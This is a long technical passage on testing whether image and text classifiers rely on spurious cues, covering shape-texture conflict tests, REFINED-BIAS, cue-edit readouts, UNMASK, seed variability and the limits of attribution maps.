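The third fault, which follows from the other two, is that some of the original human preference for shape may have arisen because people often couldn't tell what the texture was. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the icons people clicked on may also have biased them towards shape, because the icons showed the outlines of objects.

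The test images may have biased the networks toward texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so an airplane with a clock texture is surrounded by sky with the same texture. To test how much this matters, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background and left the object unchanged. A version of the shape-bias ratio corrected for accuracy rose substantially across 86 networks. The networks were the same in both tests, so the rise came entirely from the change in the images.

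### What the scoring got wrong

The networks in this test learned 1,000 ImageNet labels, but the test considers only 16 categories. If a network ranks rabbit first and cat second, and rabbit is not among the 16, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on CNNs. With all labels allowed, the CNNs gave the shape's label on 4% of the conflict images and the texture's label on 21%. With only the 16 categories allowed, these figures rose to 20% and 30%, so the restriction made the CNNs appear better at recognizing both cues.

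The full-label figures also mean that about 75% of the answers matched neither cue, so the ratio for a typical network describes a minority of its answers, on images it mostly failed to recognize.

The effect of restriction on the ratio is less clear. The averages imply a rise from 0.16 to 0.40, but the ratio changes much less for most individual networks in the same paper. For an ordinary ResNet-50, it rises from just under 0.20 to 0.22.

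The other fault is that the ratio doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue, so 8% shape and 2% texture answers score the same as 80% and 20%. The ratio can even rise while recognition gets worse. Kim and colleagues tested networks whose weights they had rounded to fewer and fewer bits, from 32 down to 2, which makes them less accurate. The ratio rose as the rounding got coarser, as if the networks were relying more on shape, but on separate images of each cue they got worse at recognizing both shape and texture.

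Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small pixel changes chosen to fool it, had a similar effect. The ratio was 0.22 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.74 for the one trained against the largest changes of one type, but the second network was worse at recognizing shape alone.

### Testing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 20 object categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass and clock, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs for each category, or 6,000 in all.

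Each shape image was made by cutting out the object, blurring its interior to remove texture, and drawing its contours in white on black. Each texture image was made by cropping patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranging them. Poor results were discarded by hand, but repeating the main comparisons without this step gave similar findings.

The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels:

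sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ

where rᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image i, and N is the number of images. A correct first choice counts 1, a second choice 1/2 and a hundredth choice 1/100. Computing this separately for shape and texture images gives a shape sensitivity and a texture sensitivity. Shape preference is then shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. This is still a ratio, with the old ratio's weakness, so the two sensitivities are the numbers to read.

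Both people and networks recognize the new images much better:

| | Old shape | Old texture | New shape | New texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, correct answers | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| People, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| CNNs, correct answers over all labels | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much people's answers agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The old textures scored 0.29, which means people often disagreed about what they were looking at.

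The networks improved partly because the design changed. In the old design, each image carries two cues and a network gives it one label, so the shape and texture figures can't add up to more than 100%. Images in the new design carry only one cue each, so the figures can exceed that limit, and they add up to 109%. Kim and colleagues also used different categories, which they chose to be distinctive.

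The single-cue design also means that REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognizes each cue when nothing competes with it, so it is not a conflict test. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.56 and a texture sensitivity of 0.57, so it recognizes both about equally well. This is consistent with the old finding that networks usually follow texture over shape when the two compete, though the faults in the old images make that finding less secure. It would be more accurate to call the REFINED-BIAS result a difference in ability, particularly since the shape and texture scores come from different categories, although Kim and colleagues say that it still measures preference.

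To validate its new test, the REFINED-BIAS paper compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with networks trained by other methods. It predicted that four families of training methods would increase shape preference and that adversarial training would not change it. The new test's results matched all five predictions, while the old test's matched only one. This is good evidence if the predictions are right, but adversarial training may change which cue wins. The result also depends on the categories, since none of the four predicted increases was statistically significant on less distinctive ones.

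Doshi and colleagues test shape recognition differently, using pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches. The patches are arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly. Since the patches are identical, their texture can't distinguish the two images, and weakening a network's response to texture can't by itself raise the score. Two networks with ImageNet accuracies of 76% and 75% scored 24% and 78% on this test.

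The two replacements give different results for training on repainted images. In the data from Kim and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted images has a shape sensitivity of 0.73, up from 0.56. Doshi and colleagues found that such training had little or no effect on their score. The results probably differ because a contour drawing contains small, informative outlines as well as the overall form, while the rearranged patches test only how the parts fit together. A tester who names "shape" as the core feature has to say whether that means small outlines or the arrangement of parts, because a network may have learned only one of them.

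### Low conflict accuracy can come from a weak core feature

Even with good images and all labels allowed, conflict accuracy depends on both the core strength and the cue's contribution. In the two-part model with normally distributed core strength, the error on conflict inputs is Φ(b − a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is the mean core strength and b is the cue's contribution, with a and b measured in standard deviations of the core strength. Park and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for worst-group error in trained classifiers, with a core term subtracted from a cue term. Each term grows with the distance between the groups in the network's internal activity and with how closely the final weights align with that difference.

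Only the difference between the two terms matters, so very different networks can have the same conflict accuracy:

| Cue b | Core a | Accuracy, cue conflicts | Accuracy, neutral cue | Accuracy, cue agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 4 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The network in the first row ignores the cue and isn't very good at the task. The network in the second row has learned the core feature better, but the cue causes errors on about 14% of conflict inputs. Conflict accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two networks, so the neutral control is needed.

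Mistakes of the first kind are common in difficult tasks. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) notes that when weak classifiers sort dogs by breed, their errors often come from insufficient learning or confusion between similar breeds. Attributing those errors to a shortcut would be wrong.

With two labels, conflict accuracy alone can rule out this explanation if it is reliably below 50%, averaged equally over the two conflict groups. A network that has learned nothing about the core feature and ignores the cue would get 50%. Lower accuracy, such as the linear classifier's score of about 30% in Puli and colleagues, means that the cue, or something that accompanies it, is shifting answers towards the wrong label. With more labels, the equivalent sign is that the network gives the cue's label more often on conflict inputs than on their neutral controls.

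### High conflict accuracy can hide an outvoted cue

The last two rows of the table have the same b, so the cue contributes equally in both. Conflict accuracy rises from 84.1% to 99.9% between them because the core feature is stronger. Conflict accuracy could therefore climb to nearly 100% during training without any reduction in residual reliance. For example, the small network with a = 5 and b = 1.11 got every conflict input right, although reversing the cue moved its score by 2.2.

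*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) selects cues by how much removing each one lowers the predicted class's score, whether or not the label changes.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of reliance in language models. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked four models which of two simulated patients should have priority. Some of the fields describing the patients carried no information about who was sicker, but changing them still moved the models' choices. When the models had no labeled examples, renaming these fields from medical measurements to social ones, with the same values, reduced this effect by 7 to 21 percentage points, and accuracy did not fall. Across the experiments, changes in accuracy did not consistently follow changes in reliance on these fields.

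A conflict test can show which cue wins on the inputs tested, at the cue strengths the tester chose. With matched neutral controls, it can also show that the spurious cue decides particular answers. If a network recognizes a gull on several neutral backgrounds but calls it a landbird over a forest, the forest has changed the answer. A perfect score supports the claim that the spurious cue decides none of the answers for the conflicts tested. It cannot support full replacement, because conflict accuracy records only which label ranked first and the cue may still have moved the scores.

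## Changing the cue or removing its information

A network can score low on a conflict test because the core feature is weak, and it can score high while still relying on the cue if the core feature outweighs it. A cue edit avoids the first problem because the same bird appears before and after the edit and is equally hard to recognize in both versions. With the right readout, a cue edit also avoids the second problem.

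The two networks discussed earlier both have a conflict accuracy of 84.1%, but one has a = 1 and b = 0, and the other has a = 2 and b = 1. Swapping the cue changes none of the first network's labels and 15.7% of the second's.

### Kinds of edit

A tester can add a cue to inputs that lack it, delete it, swap it for a value that points to another label, or randomize it by choosing each input's value independently of the label. These edits change the cue by different amounts, so they give different results for the same network. The table shows this for the two-part network with b = 1.11 and a core strength with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.

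| Edit | Size of the shift in margin | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the cue | 2.2 | 2.5% |
| Add or delete a cue that conflicts with the label | 1.1 | 2.0% |
| Add or delete a cue that agrees with the label | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| Randomize the cue | 1.1 on average | 1.2% |

On ordinary test images, most cues agree with the correct label. If 90% do, deleting the cue changes only about 0.7% of this network's predicted labels. A flip rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the edit and the inputs it was applied to.

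Swapping works well for a cue with two clear values, such as land and water, while adding works well for a cue that can be absent, such as a watermark. Deleting a cue requires putting something in its place, and a blank patch may itself affect the network. Randomizing works well for a cue with many values and no neutral one, such as an actor's name in a film review. The tester can shuffle the names among the reviews, so each name appears as often as before.

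### Flip rate, probability and margin

The flip rate misses any shift too small to change a label. The change in probability registers smaller shifts, but it shrinks when the network is very confident. The change in margin does not have this problem. With two labels, the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Swapping an agreeing cue in the network with b = 1.11 always lowers the margin by 2.2, but the effect on the probability varies widely:

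| Core strength | Margin | Probability of the correct label | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.11 to 3.89 | 99.8% to 98.0% | No |
| 1 | 2.11 to −0.11 | 89.2% to 47.3% | Yes |

The margin has no fixed scale. Doubling all of a network's scores doubles the shift in margin without changing the network's labels, so the tester should report the shift next to the network's typical margin. The average shift can also be zero even though every output changed, if the edit raises some margins and lowers others.

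Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (*Causal Effect Regularization*, 2023) measured reliance by how much the predicted probability changed when the cue was edited. They compared this with accuracy averaged over inputs where the cue agrees and inputs where it conflicts. The two measures disagreed when the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets and the spurious cue was the tweet author's race. Adding edited copies of the training examples gave the highest average accuracy, but changing race-specific wording shifted the resulting network's probabilities more than those of an ordinarily trained network. The gain in accuracy therefore did not come from relying less on the cue.

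Kumar and colleagues' proposed method had the smallest shifts in probability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their training penalizes unwanted changes in output under the same kind of edit. A network trained this way needs a test with another kind of edit.

When a cue names a particular answer, the tester can count movement towards that answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment that adds an authority's opinion to multiple-choice questions. The opinion always favors a wrong option, X, and the effect is

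P(answer = X | cue) − P(answer = X | no cue)

On 2,116 questions, adding the opinion made three language models choose X 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models already chose X about 22% of the time without the opinion, so counting every X answer as an effect of the cue would overstate the effect by about 22 percentage points.

This is a net figure. If an edit moved 10% of answers to X and another 10% away from it, the difference would be zero, although the flip rate would be 20%. The experimenters also chose an authority's opinion as the cue because it had the strongest effect of several they tried. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the result is a poor estimate of how strongly the models respond to such cues in general.

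### Control edits

A network may respond to the pixels or words altered by an edit rather than to the change in the cue. Measuring this requires a control edit of about the same size, in about the same place, that leaves the cue unchanged. In Waterbirds, where the cue is the kind of background, the control for moving a gull from the sea to a forest could be moving it to another stretch of sea, which changes about as many pixels. If the move to the forest changed 12% of predicted labels and the control changed 9%, the kind of background would account for only about 3 percentage points.

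Another control applies the same edit to a network whose training data did not link the cue to any class. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on automobile images marked with a small patch, then added the patch to test images from the other nine classes. This changed 33.5% of the network's labels, compared with 1.2% for a matched network trained without the patch, so the patch itself was barely disruptive.

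They then trained the biased network further, on clean automobiles and on patched images of other classes with their correct labels. Its flip rate fell by 23.4 points, to about 10%. Training on the same images without patches also lowered the rate, by 8.7 points, so more than a third of the improvement did not depend on the counterexamples. The network also still relied on the patch, since a rate of 10% is about eight times that of the clean network.

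To change a cue in text, testers often have a language model rewrite the passage, but the rewrite may also change the grammar or tone. *RATE* (2024) presents a correction for this problem in tests of reward models, which score the responses of other models. The tester has the passage rewritten a second time to restore the cue's original value, then compares the two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original. Side effects common to both rewrites cancel out, but those that occur in only one direction remain.

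### A procedure for text

*UNMASK* combines a screen on existing texts with edits that test what the screen finds. Its main application is natural language inference, in which a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The networks are BERT and RoBERTa, two language models adapted to this task. The procedure has five steps:

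1. The language model GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "never" or another negation.
2. After removing duplicates and faulty programs, statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. This step reduced 625 candidates to 10.
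3. The screen on texts with conflicting labels drops any pattern that the network shows no sign of following.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model judges whether the label still holds. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
5. For each accepted edit, the tester calculates the change in the network's probability for the label that the pattern predicts. The network counts as relying on the pattern if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

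All ten patterns passed the screen for both networks, so the edits did all the sorting. They confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten show the range of results:

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Edited pairs | Change in probability (points) | BERT relies on it? | RoBERTa relies on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
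| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

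For the patterns that only BERT relied on, RoBERTa's average change was under 3 points.

The last row is inconclusive, although *UNMASK* counts it as a pattern that neither network exploits. Of the ten patterns, this one has the strongest association with its label, and its average drop is larger than the one in the row above. The pattern failed the test because 27 pairs gave only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. To show that a network does not rely on a pattern, the tester needs enough pairs for the confidence interval to exclude any effect larger than the tolerance.

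Faulty edits could account for some of the measured effects. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. For natural language inference, only 45 of 50 kept the label. The other five were borderline cases, where a change such as "never" to "rarely" weakened the original meaning. If such a change turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a network that classifies the pair correctly will lower its probability of contradiction, and the test will count this as reliance on the pattern. In the worst case, five failures in 50 would produce an average drop of 10 points, which is larger than three of the five effects in the table. Such slight changes in meaning would probably produce a much smaller drop. A tester could measure the difference by repeating the analysis on edits that people have checked.

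The procedure also removes several patterns at once when they occur in the same text, so the effect of one pattern can be attributed to another. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, removing interjections along with any accompanying patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing the interjections alone had no statistically significant effect.

On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns, such as the presence of "stupid" or "terrible", had a significant effect on BERT's judgment of sentiment. *UNMASK* treats this as a successful check, on the grounds that such words express the sentiment itself and are not a shortcut. But an edit that has to keep a review negative will probably replace "terrible" with other negative words. BERT's predicted probability would then barely change even if it relied entirely on sentiment words. The result shows only that BERT can do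 without these particular words.

### Rules that training cannot tell apart

The verdicts in *UNMASK* were the same for all three training seeds, which determine random choices such as the starting weights. Other networks are less consistent. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on a task that either of two rules solves perfectly.

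Each training document lists values for various items and ends by asking for the latest value of one of them. For example, a document might state three times that a door is red and then once that it is blue, with statements about other items mixed in. The correct answer is blue. A network could find it by choosing either the door's most recent value or its rarest one. In training, both rules always give the same answer, because the old value is repeated and the current value appears only once. Recency defines the correct answer, so it is the core feature, and rarity is a spurious cue with λ = 1.

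In the two-part model, when λ = 1, the training loss is log(1 + e^(−(a+b))), which depends only on the sum of a and b. Training can lower the loss by increasing either one, so the loss doesn't determine how much the network relies on each.

To separate the rules, Liao and Liang keep the first "red" statement and change the other two to "blue". Blue is still the most recent value and the correct answer, but red is now the rarest. The length of the document and the position of the answer stay the same. The readout is

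Δ = [log p(old) − log p(current)] after the edit − [log p(old) − log p(current)] before the edit

where p is the probability that the network gives to each value. This is the amount by which the edit lowers the margin. If Δ is positive, the edit moved the network towards the rarer value. If Δ is negative, repeating the correct value made the network favor it more. A network that used only recency would have a Δ of zero. The main score is the sign fraction, the share of 400 test documents on which Δ is positive.

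As a control, Liao and Liang made the same change to an item that the question did not ask about. The control effect stayed between −0.009 and +0.015, which was less than 1% of the main effect wherever the main effect was above 1. In a few settings the main effect was as small as the control effect, and they suggest reading those results as noise.

All 75 networks got at least 99.9% of ordinary test documents right, but they responded very differently to the edit. There were three seeds for each of 25 settings, which varied in the number of repetitions and the distance between the last update and the question. In 13 settings, the sign fraction differed by more than 0.3 between seeds, and in the most extreme setting the three values were 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98. The standard error from the choice of documents was only about 0.025, so testing more documents on one network would not have revealed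 these differences between seeds.

The sign fraction ignores the size of Δ, so it can make a negligible effect look decisive. In another setting, one seed had a sign fraction of 0.13 and a median Δ of only −0.09, while a second seed had 0.97 and a median of +1.96. The edit had little effect on the first network, but in the second it typically multiplied the odds in favor of the wrong value by about seven.

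Averages over many networks were more stable. The average sign fraction rose from 0.48 with three repetitions to 0.96 with twelve, then fell to 0.88 with sixteen. The training data therefore influenced which rule the networks tended to follow, but did not determine which rule any one network followed.

The results also depended on when the networks were tested. Early in training, many networks had not learned to look up the item in the question, and some copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test before the network learned this lookup gave a sign fraction below 0.2. A tester could have concluded that these networks favored repeated values, but most of them later showed the opposite. Low accuracy would have been a sign of the problem, because copying from a fixed position gives the right answer on at most about a third of documents.

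In one run there was no such warning. The network had 100% accuracy at step 6,000. Its sign fraction was still 0.34 at step 10,000, but it rose to 0.86 by step 12,000 and ended at 0.94. The change was not visible in the accuracy or the training loss. In other runs, doubling the training schedule changed the final sign fraction by up to 0.55, even with the same seed and data.

An edit test on one finished network is good evidence about that network, even if other seeds would have given different results. Showing that a dataset or training method leads to reliance on a cue requires testing networks trained from several seeds, and the sample size is then the number of networks. To show that reliance has faded during training, the tester should compare several checkpoints (saved copies of the network from different steps), because any single one may reflect a temporary state.

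Most real datasets contain some conflict inputs, so networks trained on them from different seeds may agree more closely. In the two-part model at λ = 0.9, the loss favors one value of b. But as conflict inputs become rarer, they contribute less to the loss and so constrain the network less.

### Suppressing a cue that cannot be edited alone

Some cues are too entangled with the rest of the input for a clean edit. Texture is one, as the faults in the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues showed. Suppression only degrades the cue, and the usual readout is

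retained accuracy = (accuracy on suppressed images) / (accuracy on the originals)

Burgert and colleagues applied this to 800 photographs in 16 categories. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They suppressed shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up an object's overall form, which they call global shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts, or local shape. They tested 20 people on the same images.

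| Retained accuracy | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50 rows also show that better training considerably reduced this heavy dependence, so it is not inherent in the design. The type of image matters too, since suppressing texture substantially reduced the performance of networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs.

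The comparison between texture and shape assumes that the two operations were equally severe, but measurements by Burgert and colleagues don't support this. On scores where an unaltered image has a value of 1, the texture score was 0.52 after the bilateral filter and the shape score was 0.18 after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The two scores measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

The strength of each edit can change which cue a network appears to rely on more. Suppose texture contributes 3 to the network's margin and shape contributes 2. Removing half of the texture lowers the margin by 1.5. Removing 80% of the shape lowers it by 1.6, so the network appears to rely more on shape. If the tester removes only 60% of the shape, the margin falls by 1.2, and the network appears to rely more on texture.

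Retained accuracy also has the same blind spot as the flip rate, so the tester should report the change in margin as well.

### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to put the two kinds of suppression on a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much information about the category each operation destroys. They show that scores for low-level properties can't provide such a scale, because shifting an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the scores for shape preservation but leaves the object just as recognizable.

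The calculation starts by describing each image with a fixed set of measurements, which record how strongly patterns of different sizes and directions appear in each region and color channel. No neural network is involved. Jiang and colleagues then use the unaltered images to find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. There are at most 15 such combinations, and their values for image i form a point zᵢ. For any set of images, clean or suppressed, they calculate

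S_B = Σₖ nₖ‖μₖ − μ‖²

S_W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖², where i runs over the images in category k

J = S_B / (S_W + ε)

Here nₖ is the number of images in category k, μₖ is their average point, μ is the average over all images, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. S_B is large when the categories lie far apart, and S_W is large when the images within each category are scattered. J is therefore high when the categories form tight, well-separated clusters. The index is the proportion of this separation that an operation removes:

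SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_clean

If J falls from 4 to 1, for example, the SDI is 0.75.

They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. They applied each at many strengths and plotted retained accuracy against SDI. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. By this measure, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues concluded the opposite.

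Matching the damage explains only a small part of this reversal. Jiang and colleagues also report results for a single strength of each operation, without matching, and four of the five networks already kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. The exception was EfficientNet, which kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion. So most of the disagreement must come from the new operations and their settings.

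Differences between the operations could explain the studies' conflicting results. Gaussian blur softens outlines as well as surfaces. Burgert and colleagues found that it left 0.66 of the shape, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape. Shuffling squares cuts through outlines and creates false edges along the cuts, while a smooth distortion may leave many small outlines recognizable. Each study thus used a gentler operation on the property it found to matter less.

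The index can detect only the category information that its fixed measurements capture, and a network may use other information. Overfitting is also a risk, because Jiang and colleagues reduce the measurements to as many as 512 dimensions and then fit the separating combinations to the same 800 images that they use for J_clean. With so many dimensions, the fit can pick up chance features of those images, which inflates J_clean. Almost any alteration would then lower J, whether or not it destroyed information about the category. Calculating the index on new, unaltered photographs would test for overfitting, since the result should be close to zero if there is none.

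Neither study settles whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture, and the question may have no single answer. A tester who has to use suppression should try at least two operations for each property, over a range of strengths, and report the results at every strength. If the ranking of the properties changes with the operation, the evidence supports only a claim about those operations.

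### Detecting faulty edits

An edit that leaves part of the cue in place makes reliance look smaller than it is. To check whether any of the cue remains, the tester can train a separate classifier to recover the cue's original value from edited inputs. If the edit worked, the classifier should do no better than chance on new edited inputs where the cue is independent of the label. A simple program can check for a pattern with an exact definition, but a program that looks for "never" will miss "at no time".

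Editing can also add traces, such as a visible seam around a pasted bird. If only one version has the seam, the network may respond to the seam itself. Processing both versions the same way, by pasting the bird onto a new sea as well as a forest, addresses this. The second rewrite in *RATE* applies the same principle to text.

An edit that also damages the core feature makes reliance on the cue look larger than it is. Cutting out a bird may clip its beak, and rewriting a sentence may change what it implies. People can check for this by labeling the edited inputs without seeing the originals or knowing the purpose of the edit. Another check is to run the edited inputs through a network trained on data where the cue and the label are unrelated. If its accuracy falls too, the edit has probably changed more than the cue.

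Inputs unlike anything in training are harder to deal with because they can push the results in either direction. The edit that Liao and Liang used makes the correct value appear several times before the question, which never happened in training, so they checked how much probability the network still gave to the two competing values. In the worst setting, the two values together got an average of 59%, so much of the probability went to answers that made no sense. Excluding documents on which they got less than half changed the median effect by only 2% where their average probability was 98%, but by 14% to 63% in the ten settings where it was below 85%. The two values got the least probability where the measured effects were largest, so the largest effects were also the least precisely measured.

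## What attribution maps can and cannot show

Attribution maps are far better suited to suggesting cues than to showing that a network has stopped using one. A tester can edit a cue only after identifying it, but a map scores every part of an image without changing anything, so it can draw attention to a cue that nobody had suspected. People still use maps as evidence that a network has dropped a cue, for example by concluding that it now relies on the gull instead of the forest because the map used to highlight the forest and now highlights the gull.

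### Gradients and baselines

The simplest map is the input gradient. For a score F and one part of the input xᵢ, such as the brightness of a pixel, it is

gradientᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

A gradient map gives each pixel the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone changes very slightly. It can miss a pixel that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

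They propose integrated gradients to fix this. The method compares the input x with a baseline input x′:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the first factor is how far that part of the input moves. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores of all the parts add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

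The baseline represents the absence of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing one for which the network's score is near zero, and they suggest a black image for object recognition. But any part of the input that equals the baseline gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, a solid black patch gets none even if it alone decides the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to choices that papers leave unstated, including the baseline.

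Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it when parts of the input interact. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give x₁ the whole output of 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. SHAP, another common method, switches the parts from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each part's effect on the output over every order, which gives each part ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. The difference is serious for a tester because, if x₂ is the cue, integrated gradients give it zero even though deleting it would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

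### From a map to a number

To compare maps, testers usually calculate the share of attribution that falls on a region:

share = (sum of |scoreᵢ| over the region) / (sum of |scoreᵢ| over the whole input)

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) calls this Importance Mass when the region is the object the network should classify. Absolute values stop positive and negative scores from cancelling, but they also hide whether a region supports or opposes the label, and their total no longer equals the difference in output.

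The cue's share of attribution can fall because attribution to something else has grown. In the two-part network, with core and cue both at +1 and a baseline of 0 for each, the cue's share is b/(a + b). The table uses the best b for each a at λ = 0.9.

| Core a | Cue b | Cue's share of attribution | Shift in score when the cue is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 61% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 39% | 2.6 |
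| 5 | 1.11 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 10% | 2.2 |

From the first row to the last, the cue's share falls by five-sixths, but its effect on the score falls by less than a third. Between the last two rows, the share nearly halves, but the effect barely changes. A series of maps from this network would look like steady progress towards full replacement of the cue. The tester should therefore also report the sum of the signed scores on the cue, in units of the network's output.

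### Why equal scores can hide different responses

Even that sum does not determine how the network would respond to an edit. Suppose x is the strength of a cue, with x = 2 in the input and x = 0 in the baseline. With a single variable, completeness makes the integrated-gradients score equal to the output at x = 2 minus the output at x = 0, regardless of the outputs at values in between.

| Response to the cue | Output at x = 0, 1, 2 | Integrated gradients | Gradient at x = 2 | Change in output when x goes from 2 to 1.8 |
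|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1, then stays flat | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Rises to 1, then falls back | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two responses have the same integrated-gradients score, but only the straight line reacts to a small edit. The third has a score of zero, like a network that ignores the cue altogether. Yet it reacts most strongly to the small edit, and moving the cue to the midpoint changes its output by 1. (The table gives the gradient with its sign.)

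In this one-variable case, the score correctly measures how much the output would change if the cue were set to its baseline value. This amounts to a single cue edit, and it is a mistake to assume the score also applies to other edits.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). In their setup, a tester wants to know how a network responds when one feature varies within some distance of its present value. The tester must use only the attribution scores to choose between two possibilities, for instance that the output stays constant and that it changes by at least some amount.

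The theorem has three conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
2. The baseline gives some weight to values of the feature outside the range that the tester is asking about.
3. The class of possible networks is rich enough to include networks that behave in either way within that range and follow simple piecewise-linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

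Under these conditions, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of a correct verdict across all networks of the first kind, and sensitivity is its lowest across all networks of the second kind. Guessing by coin flip, without the map, gives ½ + ½ = 1, and no rule can guarantee a higher sum.

The one-variable example shows the idea of the proof. The score is the output at x = 2 minus the output at x = 0. However the network responds between x = 1.5 and x = 2.5, its output at 0 can still take any value, so changing the response only below 1.5 can produce any score without altering the network's behavior near the input. Two networks that differ in the way the tester cares about can therefore have the same score.

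This worst-case result covers every network in the class, including ones that training might never produce, so it doesn't prove that maps are useless on networks in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. To find the true response, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images. However, each "feature" in the image experiments was a single pixel, and the experimenters did not plant a cue, so the results provide little evidence about attribution summed over a whole watermark.

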